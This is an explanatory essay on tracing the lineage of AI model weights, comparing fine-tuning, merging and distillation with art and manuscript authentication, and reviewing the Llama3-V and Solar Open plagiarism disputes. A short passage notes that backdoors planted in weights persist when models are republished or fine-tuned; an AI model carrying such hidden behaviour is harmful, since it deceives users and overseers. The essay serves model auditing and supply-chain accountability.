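# Establishing the lineage of model weights, with lessons from the authentication of art and manuscripts

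## How models are made from other models, and how paintings and manuscripts are authenticated

The lineage of an artificial intelligence model is the history of which earlier models it was made from, and how. Training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so many developers alter a model that someone else has published, and they do not always say so. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and its field for naming a model's parent is optional and unchecked. More than 60% of the models there have no parent listed, according to an earlier survey of the site by Horwitz and colleagues, cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

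Even a stated lineage may be wrong. The networking company Cisco, which publishes a tool for tracing models, warns that a developer can describe a model as "trained from scratch" when it is a modified copy of another. Commercial products also mix sources. Cisco cites Composer 2, which the coding-software company Cursor built partly on the openly published model Kimi 2.5.

Art historians and manuscript scholars also have to work out where an object came from when its records are missing or false, and they have had much longer to learn which kinds of evidence fail and how.

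### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the network computes. California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, defines a model weight in nearly the same way, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA's copy of the act, 2025). A model labeled "7B" has about seven billion weights, stored in a file of roughly 15 gigabytes.

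A model's architecture is separate from its weights. It specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Cisco notes that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use much the same building blocks, so a matching architecture cannot show whether one company copied another's weights or trained its own.

Before training begins, the developer fills the weights with random numbers, a step called initialisation. Training then uses a very large number of examples to adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the network's errors. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they use the same architecture and data. A common way to compare two sets of weights is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers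 point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, with an unrelated model of the same shape and found a similarity of 0.003.

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, saved its one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 checkpoints of it, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). So "the model" may mean any of these checkpoints, and others can build on one from the middle of training.

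### Making a new model from an old one

In fine-tuning, a developer starts with a complete copy of an existing model's weights instead of random numbers and trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write this as $\theta' = \mathrm{FT}(\theta, D, c)$, where $\theta$ is the parent's weights, $D$ the new data, $c$ the training settings and $\theta'$ the child's weights. The child's weights usually stay close to the parent's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, fine-tuned versions of one base model that people later merge typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more with each other.

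Continued pretraining also starts from a copy of all the weights, but the new data is larger and broader, and may run to many billions of tokens of general text, code or scientific writing. The weights therefore tend to move further from their starting values.

A low-rank adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is a square table of weights, $d$ numbers on a side, the new model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is $d$ numbers tall and $r$ wide, and $A$ is $r$ tall and $d$ wide. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) used $d = 384$ and $r = 8$ in one experiment, so the addition had 6,144 numbers, compared with 147,456 in the original table. The developer can publish the adapter by itself, in a file that contains none of the parent's weights but is useless without them, or can add $BA$ to $W$ and publish the whole parent, slightly changed.

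Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model without further training. In the simplest case, each new weight is a weighted average of the parents' weights at the same position, $W = \sum_i \alpha_i W_i$, where the shares $\alpha_i$ add to one. Bin Adil and Aamir find that the mainstream methods are all close to this form. The parents are normally fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the merged model's weights derive from every parent and, through them, from the base.

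Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, often by setting them to zero. The remaining weights keep the values they had in the parent unless the developer trains the model again.

Quantisation keeps all of a model's weights but rounds each one to a lower precision, so the file is smaller and the model runs on cheaper hardware. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a quantised copy that takes up 4.4 gigabytes.

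In distillation, a developer collects outputs from a "teacher" model and trains a "student" to reproduce them, which passes on behaviour without copying weights. The teacher need not be open, since the developer can use answers from a paid service. The method can also be inexpensive because it may need few examples. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The student's initial weights may be random or come from a third model. If they come from a third model, the student's weights descend from that model while some of its behaviour comes from the teacher, and an investigator who finds one of these links has not ruled out the other.

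Thakur and Khoury call models produced by fine-tuning, adapters, pruning, quantisation or merging "weight descendants". They exclude a student model trained from fresh weights, however closely it imitates its teacher. Not all licences and laws use the same boundary.

These operations often happen in sequence, even within one laboratory. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a later Ai2 model family in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*. Ai2 pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens. It then continued training in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on more selective data, and merged the results. It trained the merged model on long documents to produce a base model, from which it developed one version that writes out its reasoning and another that answers directly. After the first release, it continued its best run of reinforcement learning,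 which rewards good answers, for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The lineage therefore split, merged and split again before anyone outside Ai2 modified the model. Making the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and the later training of the first reasoning model took about nine days. Anyone who starts from the published base model avoids the 47 days of training, which is the main reason people build on other people's models, whether or not they say so.

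### What an investigator can see

How much of this an outsider can check depends on their access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model. They can also run the model, so they can observe everything that people with less access can.

Grey-box access gives probabilities but no weights. In Ogawa and colleagues' version, the investigator supplies a prompt and a continuation and receives the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token of the continuation. For example, the investigator could supply "The capital of France is" and "Paris" to see how strongly the model favours "Paris". These values do not depend on the random sampling that varies a chatbot's answers, so a second investigator can reproduce them exactly. Some commercial services return such values.

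With black-box access, the investigator sees only the text that the model generates. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model can often reach the result only through the contractor's interface, and must work out from the generated text whether the contractor started from the model named in the agreement.

Distillation transfers no weights, so the student's weights need not resemble the teacher's. Even an investigator who has both sets of weights may therefore learn more about this kind of lineage by comparing the text the two models write.

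### How experts authenticate paintings and manuscripts

A person who doubts a painting or a manuscript can look into its past owners, ask an expert about its style, or examine it physically. Colby College's *Determining Authenticity & Detecting Forgeries* lists the same three methods, and the Kallir Research Institute's *Art Authentication is Not an Exact Science* reports that conservation scientist James Martin compares them to the legs of a stool.

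A work's provenance is its ownership history. Technical papers often use this word for models too, but "lineage" is less confusing there, since who has owned a model and what its developer made it from are different facts. Ideally, sale records, letters and inventories trace the work from its maker to its present owner without a gap. But the Kallir Research Institute warns that people can easily invent such histories, and many prominent collectors have owned fakes. A good provenance supports other evidence but cannot replace it.

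Connoisseurship is the judgement of someone who has studied an artist's whole output and can say whether the style, medium and technique of a doubtful work fit. It often comes before laboratory tests because, according to Northern Arizona University's *Connoisseurship, Scientific Analysis, and Provenance*, those tests are expensive and often damage the object. But a connoisseur's judgement is hard to audit, since two connoisseurs may disagree and neither will have a measurement to support their view.

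Physical examination covers pigments, paper, ink, canvas and other materials. Martin exposed the forgeries in the scandal around Knoedler, a New York gallery, by proving that the paintings contained anachronistic and untypical materials. Such evidence is much better at refuting an attribution than at confirming it. A pigment first made after the artist's death rules the artist out, but forgers can buy old materials, so a pigment of the right date doesn't prove the work is authentic.

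All three were used to examine a sheet of paper at the University of Michigan. According to the Bentley Historical Library's *Discovering a Forgery*, the university received the sheet in 1938 and treasured it as Galileo's own draft notes on the moons of Jupiter. Nick Wilding, a historian at Georgia State University, saw an image of it and thought it looked wrong. "It just kind of jumps out as weird," he said, citing the handwriting, word choice and ink colour, according to Smithsonian Magazine. This judgement of style proved little by itself. Wilding then asked the library for the sheet's ownership history and a picture of its watermark, the maker's pattern in the paper.

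The university's investigators found no trace of the manuscript before 1930, according to CBS News. Its watermark included the letters "BMO", for the Italian city of Bergamo, and they found no other document with that mark from before 1770, more than a century after Galileo died in 1642. The gap in ownership is weak evidence, since many genuine papers went unrecorded in private hands for centuries. The watermark is much stronger evidence, though it also depends on a search that found nothing, and an earlier sheet with the same mark would refute it. The university concluded from the combined evidence that the manuscript was a twentieth-century forgery. The forger was probably Tobia Nicotra, an Italian who regularly sold fakes in the United States and whom a Milan court convicted in 1934 over a false Mozart autograph, according to Discover Magazine.

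Each of these methods has a rough counterpart for models. A developer's records and model descriptions serve as an ownership history, a model's outputs are something like its style, and its weights are the material that a laboratory can measure. But the Michigan watermark was damning because it dated the paper, and weights contain no date, so a strong resemblance between two sets of weights doesn't show which is older.

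### Relatedness, order and duty

For that reason it helps to keep three questions apart: whether two models are related, which of them came first, and what duties follow.

A test can show that two models share ancestry without showing which came from the other. For example, the score that Thakur and Khoury compute from two sets of weights stays the same when the models are swapped. It may also be that neither model came from the other. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same open model produce siblings, whose weights will closely resemble each other even though neither company used the other's work.

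Ogawa and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model can inherit a weakness from its parent, but a weakness that first appears in the fine-tuned model does not pass back to the parent, so anyone tracing a flaw needs to know which model was derived from the other. A company that accuses a rival of copying its model also needs to show this, because resemblance alone would equally support the rival's claim that the company was the one that copied.

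The question of duties is about licence terms rather than technology. Some open models have licences whose restrictions depend, for example, on the size of the company using them. Proof that a product descends from such a model identifies the relevant licence, but whether the product breaches it depends on what the licence says about modified copies, merged models and student models trained on the original's outputs.

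## What it means for one model to derive from another

The word "derivative" has no agreed meaning, so a licence that covers "derivatives" of a model is unclear. Cisco observes that two reviewers can disagree about whether a pair of models is related, and both can defend their answer. Two definitions are precise enough to test on awkward cases. Cisco wrote one for companies that need to know where the models they use came from, and computer scientists at Stanford University wrote the other to support a statistical test.

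### Causal chains and random starting points

Cisco published its definition in 2026 as the Model Provenance Constitution. It links two models if, and only if, a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. Any one of five conditions is enough:

- direct descent, where training started from a trained checkpoint of the other model;
- indirect descent, where one model was the other's teacher in distillation;
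- mechanical transformation, which covers quantisation, pruning, merging and changes of file format;
- identity, where one file is a byte-for-byte copy of the other;
- transitivity, which covers any combination of these, so a fine-tuned version of a quantised copy still counts.

Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as a link. One is independent reproduction. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch, so Cisco treats the two as unrelated. A shared vocabulary, training objective or random seed does not count either, nor does being a different size of model in the same product family. If a shared architecture were enough to establish a link, a licensor could make claims against the developer of every model with a popular design, and auditors would get many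 false positives.

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* applies a looser standard than Cisco's own definition. According to its documentation, the tool first compares descriptions of the two architectures. If they match closely enough, it reports a "Confirmed Match", and the comparison of weights does not affect that result. By the Constitution's standard, such a match confirms only that the architectures agree.

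The Stanford definition starts from a network's random initial weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write a finished model as $\theta = A(\theta^0)$, where $\theta^0$ is the initial weights and $A$ is everything that happens to them afterwards, including the choice of training data and the order in which the model sees it. They treat $A$ as fixed and only $\theta^0$ as random. Two models are then independent if $\theta_1^0 \perp \theta_2^0$, which means that knowing one set of initial weights gives no information about the other. Treating only the initial weights as random lets the researchers calculate how often two independent models would look as alike as a given pair does, at least when nobody has tried to disguise the resemblance.

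Independence between two models is symmetric, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether one model derives from the other or both derive from a common parent. Strictly, then, they define relatedness rather than derivation.

Each of Cisco's conditions has a direction, from a source to a product. It seems best to read the causal chain as running only that way. If it could also run backwards, two unrelated teachers that supplied outputs for the same student would count as linked to each other. If it runs only forwards, siblings share an ancestor but do not derive from each other.

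### Six hard cases

The table applies Cisco's test for a link and Zhu and colleagues' test for dependence to six pairs of models. In the first two pairs, the models started from different random weights.

| Pair of models | Linked? | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher and a student distilled from it | Yes | No |
| A model and another trained on its synthetic data | No | No |
| Two training runs from one random seed | No | Yes |
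| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | No | No |
| Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B | Yes | Yes |
| A merged model and the parent that supplied 1% of it | Yes | Yes |

#### Distillation

All sides agree on the facts of distillation. The student's training data includes the teacher's outputs. Zhu and colleagues hold training data fixed, so the teacher's influence becomes part of $A$, whereas Cisco counts that influence. If the teacher's weights had been different, the teacher would have produced different answers, and training on them would have given the student different weights.

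Other researchers prefer the narrower view. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, annotators marked a model as derived only if it was made by further training, quantising or merging another model's weights, so a student model with fresh weights would not qualify.

Student models often start from one model's weights and train on another's outputs. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made two of its R1-Distill models by taking the weights of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training them on text from R1, DeepSeek's own much larger reasoning model. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, the resulting models derive only from Qwen2.5-Math, while under Cisco's they also derive from R1.

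Leaving R1 out of the lineage would omit a real influence. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve models that developers had made by further training these two models, and found statistical traces of R1's writing in all twelve. The Stanford definition is the right one for an accusation of copied weights, but tracing where a model's behaviour came from requires a definition closer to Cisco's.

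#### Synthetic data

Cisco's position is harder to defend on synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model generated. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, states that formal distillation creates a link, but training on synthetic data alone "currently" does not.

Yet the computation can be identical. A developer has one model answer a set of prompts, then adjusts a second model to make those answers more probable. In symbols, training reduces

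$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y_t$ is each successive token of the first model's answer, and $p$ is the probability that the second model gives it. The formula is the same whether the developer calls this distillation or synthetic data.

One option is to reserve "formal distillation" for methods in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and not only its text. That definition would be clear, but it would exclude the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on text, and any student trained on the written answers of a paid service. Requiring a minimum quantity of data would not work much better, since distillation may need few examples. A test based on the developer's intentions would be very hard for outsiders to apply.

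Researchers already classify training on another model's output in different ways. *Training Data Provenance Verification* tests whether a model was trained on images from a particular generator, and treats this as a question about data. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) treats the matter as one of model lineage, tracing a student model's sentences to the models behind them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also counts text as something that can derive from a model. If we accept this and Cisco's transitivity, a complete chain of derivation runs from the first model through its text to a second model trained on that text.

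There is still a good reason not to treat every model trained on another model's text as derived from it. The public web now contains a great deal of chatbot text, so nearly every new model would then derive from a few popular chatbots, and calling a model "derived" would no longer distinguish it from others.

So Cisco's distinction between distillation and synthetic data does not seem to reflect a difference in mechanism. A more workable distinction would separate developers who deliberately collect an identified model's answers to train on from those who pick up machine-written text along with the rest of the web. Records of the training data could show which had happened. Much of what Cisco now calls synthetic data would then count as distillation. Cisco has left room for such a change by listing synthetic-data pipelines among the "open frontiers" and committing to revise the Constitution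 as methods develop.

#### Two runs from one seed

A seed is a number from which a computer generates a repeatable series of apparently random values. Two runs with the same seed, architecture and software therefore start with the same weights, so Zhu and colleagues count them as dependent. Cisco excludes them because, it says, a shared seed does not constitute shared weights. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the two runs can share every weight before the first training step. Cisco's condition of direct descent gives a better reason for the exclusion, since it requires a *trained* checkpoint and untrained weights contain nothing learned from training.

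Shared initial weights leave a lasting trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a network favours certain tokens before any training, that the random seed used to set its initial weights determines which ones, and that these preferences remain detectable at any later stage. Even so, the seed may not be why two models with the same trace behave alike. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models from the same initial weights on the same data in different orders. The models developed distinctive patterns early on, but the differences shrank as training continued. Models with different initial weights and the same data order also converged, which suggests that much of the eventual likeness came from the data.

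For licences and safety, Cisco's answer is more useful, because neither run used anything learned in the other. The Stanford finding of dependence is also correct, but an investigator has to rule out a shared seed before alleging that anyone copied a trained model. A shared seed is most likely within one laboratory, or where somebody has rerun a published training recipe.

#### Different sizes of one product

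Meta trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B separately, so they are unrelated under both definitions despite their similar names. Llama 3.2-3B, however, does derive from Llama 3.1-8B. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that, by Meta's account, the company made the 3B model by pruning Llama 3.1 and then training what remained with distillation. Zhu and colleagues could identify which layers of the larger model the smaller one's layers came from.

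Cisco's exclusion for different sizes must therefore mean only that a shared brand name does not show derivation, since one size of a product can derive from another. *Inherited Weights* (2026) uses "family" for a set of models that share a pretrained ancestor. By that definition, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B belong to one family, but the two Llama 2 models do not.

#### A merge with 1% from one parent

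Suppose a developer merges models A and B as $W = 0.99\,W_A + 0.01\,W_B$. Cisco's summary of its conditions sets no minimum share, so the merged model derives from B. Chang and colleagues state that a derivation either occurred or did not, although the similarity it leaves can be strong or weak. Under the Stanford definition, the merged model also depends on B for any share above zero.

The link can be hard to detect. If A and B were unrelated and their weights similar in overall size, the cosine similarity between the merged model and B would be only about 0.01, close to that of unrelated models. Usually, though, A and B share a base model, so all three models are dependent with or without the 1% from B. The Stanford definition therefore does not distinguish between a developer who used B and one who did not. Cisco's definition does, but an investigator may be unable to determine which case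 applies.

Setting a minimum share would be ambiguous because "1%" can mean different things. A developer might average in 1% of every weight from B, or copy B's weights unchanged into one part that makes up 1% of the model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a hybrid architecture, has only some layers from Mistral-7B. A part copied whole may keep doing what it did in B, while a 1% average may have no noticeable effect. Recording the parent, the method and the share would be more informative, and the people who write licences or safety rules could then decide how much is too much.

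### Why an exact copy of a model is not a forgery

The comparison between model weights and paintings fails most clearly for copies. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called a work autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine", and allographic otherwise. Painting is autographic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains that only the canvas Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*, so even a perfect replica would not be genuine. Music is allographic, so an orchestra that plays Beethoven's Fifth from a newly printed score gives a genuine performance.

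A Rembrandt etching exists in many originals, but each must come from the plate that Rembrandt used. Having many copies therefore does not make a work allographic. Goodman later defined a work as allographic if one can identify an instance of it without knowing how, when or by whom it was produced.

Model weights are like music in that an exact copy is as genuine as the original. D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*, argue that digital images are allographic because anyone who copies all the bits of an image file has made another genuine instance of the image. Likewise, a byte-identical copy of Llama 2 is Llama 2 and computes the same function. No laboratory could distinguish Meta's first file from a later download by its contents, which have no equivalent of a manuscript's old paper or watermark. An art expert's most basic question, whether this is the original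 object, therefore does not help with weights.

People can still lie about a model, and an example from D'Cruz and Magnus helps show how. They imagine a student who copies Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks* and a poem by Ezra Pound. She commits forgery if she offers her painting as a Hopper, but she may honestly call it her own work. Her copy of the poem, however, really is Pound's poem, and she does wrong only if she claims to have written it.

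The typical offence with models is like the one with the poem. A developer publishes someone else's weights, perhaps slightly altered, and claims to have trained them from scratch. The weights are genuine, but their stated history is false. This history is easy to falsify because, as Cisco warns, people can fake the documentation in a model repository and remove or change its metadata.

The opposite lie, passing off other weights under a famous name, looks more like forgery. If the developer has published the real file, anyone can expose the lie by comparing the two. Otherwise, the dispute again depends on where the file came from. Philosophers also dispute how firm Goodman's line is for texts. *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* rejects the argument that nobody can forge an existing literary work.

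In a manuscript, the sheet of paper is autographic and the text on it is allographic. The University of Michigan's supposed Galileo manuscript is a forged sheet, but an accurate modern transcription of notes that Galileo did write would still contain his text. Methods for tracing how texts were copied are therefore a better guide to model lineage than methods for authenticating paintings.

A model's history may still be relevant to what the model is. Critics of Goodman object that every work of art is partly a historical product. D'Cruz and Magnus reply that some works are both a historical product and a formal structure, and that talk about them is ambiguous between the two.

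An extreme case shows why the ambiguity matters for models. Suppose someone repeats a published training run with the same seed and data and gets exactly the same weights. This is possible in principle, though small rounding differences between processors make it unlikely. Goodman considered a literary parallel, Jorge Luis Borges's story of Pierre Menard, who sets out to write a novel that matches *Don Quixote* word for word. Goodman concluded that Menard had produced another instance of Cervantes's work. By the same reasoning, the repeated run produces the same model, even though nobody copied any weights. Matching bytes therefore prove that two models are the same, and they are overwhelming evidence, though not proof, that someone copied the weights.

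### Publisher, operator, data and behaviour

Lineage is only one of the things people mean when they ask where a model comes from. Chang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of fact about a model's supply chain:

- which organisations developed, licensed and released it;
- what its weights derive from;
- where its training data came from;
- which other models supplied synthetic data, labels, critiques or rewards for its training;
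- who hosts it and can update it;
- how it behaves.

A model's publisher, the developer of its original weights, the source of its behaviour and its operator can all be different parties, as with AceReason-Nemotron-7B. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, published the model after training it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so its weights began at Alibaba and some of its behaviour came from DeepSeek's R1. Anyone who downloads it can run it without involving any of the three companies. Its publisher is American, but calling it an American model is misleading about where its weights came from.

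Whether a model's lineage matters depends on the risk. A hospital that runs one of Alibaba's models on its own isolated computers need not send Alibaba any patient data, and Alibaba cannot update or switch off the hospital's copy. Those risks depend on who operates the model, not on its lineage. Lineage matters a great deal for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody planted in the weights, because releasing the model under a new publisher's name does not remove them. *Inherited Weights* lists backdoors and memorised training data among the things a fine-tuned model can inherit from its base unnoticed.

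A model's training data can also come from a different source than its weights. NVIDIA has used Alibaba's Qwen models to generate synthetic data, so even a model that NVIDIA trained from its own initial weights may have been trained partly on Qwen's output.

Chang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with influence through training data but don't establish it. VAIL ranked models by how similarly they respond to the same inputs. For ten models with NVIDIA's own base weights, Qwen models made up an average of 20.4% of the hundred nearest neighbours, compared with 14.9% of the whole catalogue. When Cisco ranked models by the similarity of their weights, the Qwen share for nine such NVIDIA models was 11.9%, almost exactly what chance would give. Influence through training data would explain the difference, but so might the different catalogues and methods, or sampling variation, as Chang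 and colleagues point out.

Distillation can also leave no visible likeness. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* describes a pattern in how small language models internally arrange categories of statements. The researchers predicted that shared lineage would explain it, and tested this with two models trained from scratch without a teacher. Both showed the pattern more strongly than the two Llama 3.2 models that Meta had pruned and distilled.

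## Which resemblances are evidence of descent

Any two good language models agree about most things. Both will answer that Paris is the capital of France, which does not help an investigator determine whether one derives from the other. Manuscript scholars have the same difficulty, because two copies of a work agree in nearly every word. They set aside the correct agreements and compare the mistakes.

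### The rule of shared errors

In the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), a guide to working out how manuscripts descend from one another, the philologist Paolo Chiesa explains why shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct readings. Copyists working from different sources can each transcribe a passage accurately, so a shared correct reading does not show that their copies are related. The University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* adds that the archetype, the lost copy from which all the surviving ones descend, would already have contained such readings. When copies share a mistake, the most likely explanation is usually that one copyist made it and later copyists reproduced it. "Mistake" here covers any departure from the original, including a copyist's deliberate improvements.

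According to Chiesa, a shared mistake shows kinship only if it is unlikely to happen twice and hard to correct. Scholars call such a mistake an indicative error. Leaving a name out of a list of similar names fails the first condition, since several copyists could do it independently. A slip of grammar that later copyists can easily repair fails the second, since some members of the family will lack it and a scholar who groups manuscripts by it will wrongly leave them out.

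Chiesa's example is the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the emperor Claudius. Its three main manuscripts, known as S, V and L, date from the ninth to the twelfth centuries. At one point a character complains about the murder of "tot ac talibus viris" ("so many and such illustrious men"). S has the correct words, but V and L both have "actibus" for "ac talibus", which makes no sense. Chiesa concludes that V and L descend from an earlier manuscript that already contained the mistake.

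V and L also share "nimium" ("a lot") where Seneca wrote "mimum", a type of theatre performance. This is weaker evidence because "nimium" looks like "mimum" and was a much more common word, so both copyists could have made the same substitution independently.

All three manuscripts have "fama" or "famam" ("fame") where Seneca wrote "Fabam", and Chiesa takes this to show that all three share an ancestor. This case seems no stronger than "nimium", since a familiar word again replaced an unfamiliar one that looks similar. All the manuscripts also seem to lack a large part of the story between chapters 7 and 8, which is better evidence. Two copyists would be unlikely to lose the same passage independently, and no later copyist could restore it by guessing.

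### The rule as a likelihood ratio

Statisticians can express the same idea as a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{descent})}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{no descent})}$$

To weigh a feature that a model shares with its suspected parent, divide the chance that the model would have it if it descends from that parent by the chance that it would have it otherwise. Chiesa's two conditions are that a mistake is hard to correct and unlikely to happen twice. The first makes the ratio's numerator high, because most descendants keep the mistake. The second makes the denominator low, because few unrelated copies have it. A correct reading is common in both groups, so its ratio is close to 1 and it is little evidence of descent.

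The probability that a shared quirk comes from descent depends on how likely descent was to begin with. Suppose that 90% of a model's descendants share one of its quirks, and that 2% of unrelated models do too. Among 10,000 pairs of models, of which 100 are parent and descendant, 90 of those 100 pairs would share the quirk, as would 198 of the 9,900 unrelated pairs. A pair that shares the quirk would therefore have a 90 in 288 chance of being parent and descendant, or about 31%, even though the quirk is 45 times as common among descendants as among unrelated models.

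A second quirk with the same rates leaves 81 related pairs and about 4 unrelated ones, which raises the probability to about 95%. This calculation assumes the quirks are independent, meaning that an unrelated model with the first quirk is no more likely than any other unrelated model to have the second. Shared training data can easily make quirks dependent. If both come from the same popular website, perhaps half of the unrelated models with the first quirk will also have the second. Then 99 unrelated pairs remain instead of 4, and the probability is only 45%.

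The 2% rate has to be estimated from control models, and a handful is not enough. If an investigator tests 50 unrelated models and finds the quirk in none, the true rate could still be about 6%, which would reduce the ratio from 45 to 15.

The comparison with manuscripts only partly holds here. A Latinist can see that "actibus" is nonsense without looking at another copy, but a weight of 0.013 is neither right nor wrong. An examiner therefore has to compare weights with those of control models instead of with a correct text. A shared feature can be evidence of descent without being a mistake, as long as unrelated models rarely have it.

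### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, a team that included two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. Other developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Yicai Global reported that the two had the same structure and configuration file, but a shared design is weak evidence that the weights are related.

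The Tsinghua Bamboo Slips were much harder to explain away. These are Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC), written in ink on strips of bamboo. ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, said the Chinese team had spent several months scanning them character by character, according to China Daily. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist on the team, said it had never made this data public. Yet Llama3-V could also read the slips, and it even made the same mistakes as the team's model, Liu said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. An unrelated model had almost no way to learn this skill, so even Llama3-V's correct readings were evidence of descent.

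A second-hand account of the comparison on the website BestHub gives figures for 1,000 images of slips. The two models gave identical answers for 87% of them, far more than any other pair tested. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If the errors had been independent, both models would have misread about 46 of the same images. That baseline is too low, though, because some characters are probably hard for any model to read.

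Shared wrong answers are more revealing. The two models gave the same answer on about 870 images and were both right on 752, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 118. Unrelated models might confuse some of the same similar-looking characters, but they seem unlikely to do so this often.

The Stanford team first replied that its work predated MiniCPM and that it had reused only the tokenizer. But reusing a tokenizer does not enable a model to read ancient characters in a photograph. The claim that its work came first was also implausible, since Tsinghua's team had the scans and, according to Liu, the Stanford team did not.

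The shared mistakes could also have come from distillation, if the team had trained a model on MiniCPM's answers. But copied weights fit better than distillation with BestHub's report that adding a small amount of random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

The team withdrew the model. Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024). The South China Morning Post quoted them as conceding that "our architecture is very similar", which is a smaller admission than saying they had copied the weights.

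### Solar Open and GLM

On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused the Korean company Upstage of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, which was made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train their models from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate one team. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some normalisation weights in the two models.

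Normalisation weights rescale the numbers that pass through a network, which keeps training stable. Each set in these two models contains 4,096 weights, and such weights normally start at 1. This makes cosine similarity a very poor test of descent. Suppose that one model's weights are $a_i = 1 + x_i$ and the other's are $b_i = 1 + y_i$, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are unrelated random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Then

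$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99.$$

The random parts nearly cancel out in the numerator, because they are unrelated, and add only 1% to each sum of squares in the denominator. Two sets of weights that have nothing in common except an average of 1 therefore score 0.99. If we subtract the average from each set, only the random parts remain, and for 4,096 weights their similarity is usually within 0.03 of 0. With a standard deviation of about 0.18 instead of 0.1, the unrelated weights would score 96.8%, the same as Ko's figure.

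In *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI corrected its earlier argument. It added INTELLECT-3, a known descendant that its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated control. For each pair, the table gives the results for the layer with the highest raw similarity.

| Pair of models | Raw cosine similarity | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
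| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The raw score is as high for Phi as for Solar, the model under suspicion, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If Solar came from GLM, its tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth more than GLM's thirtieth. But the raw similarity averaged 0.950 for layers in the same position, only slightly above the 0.940 for layers in different positions.

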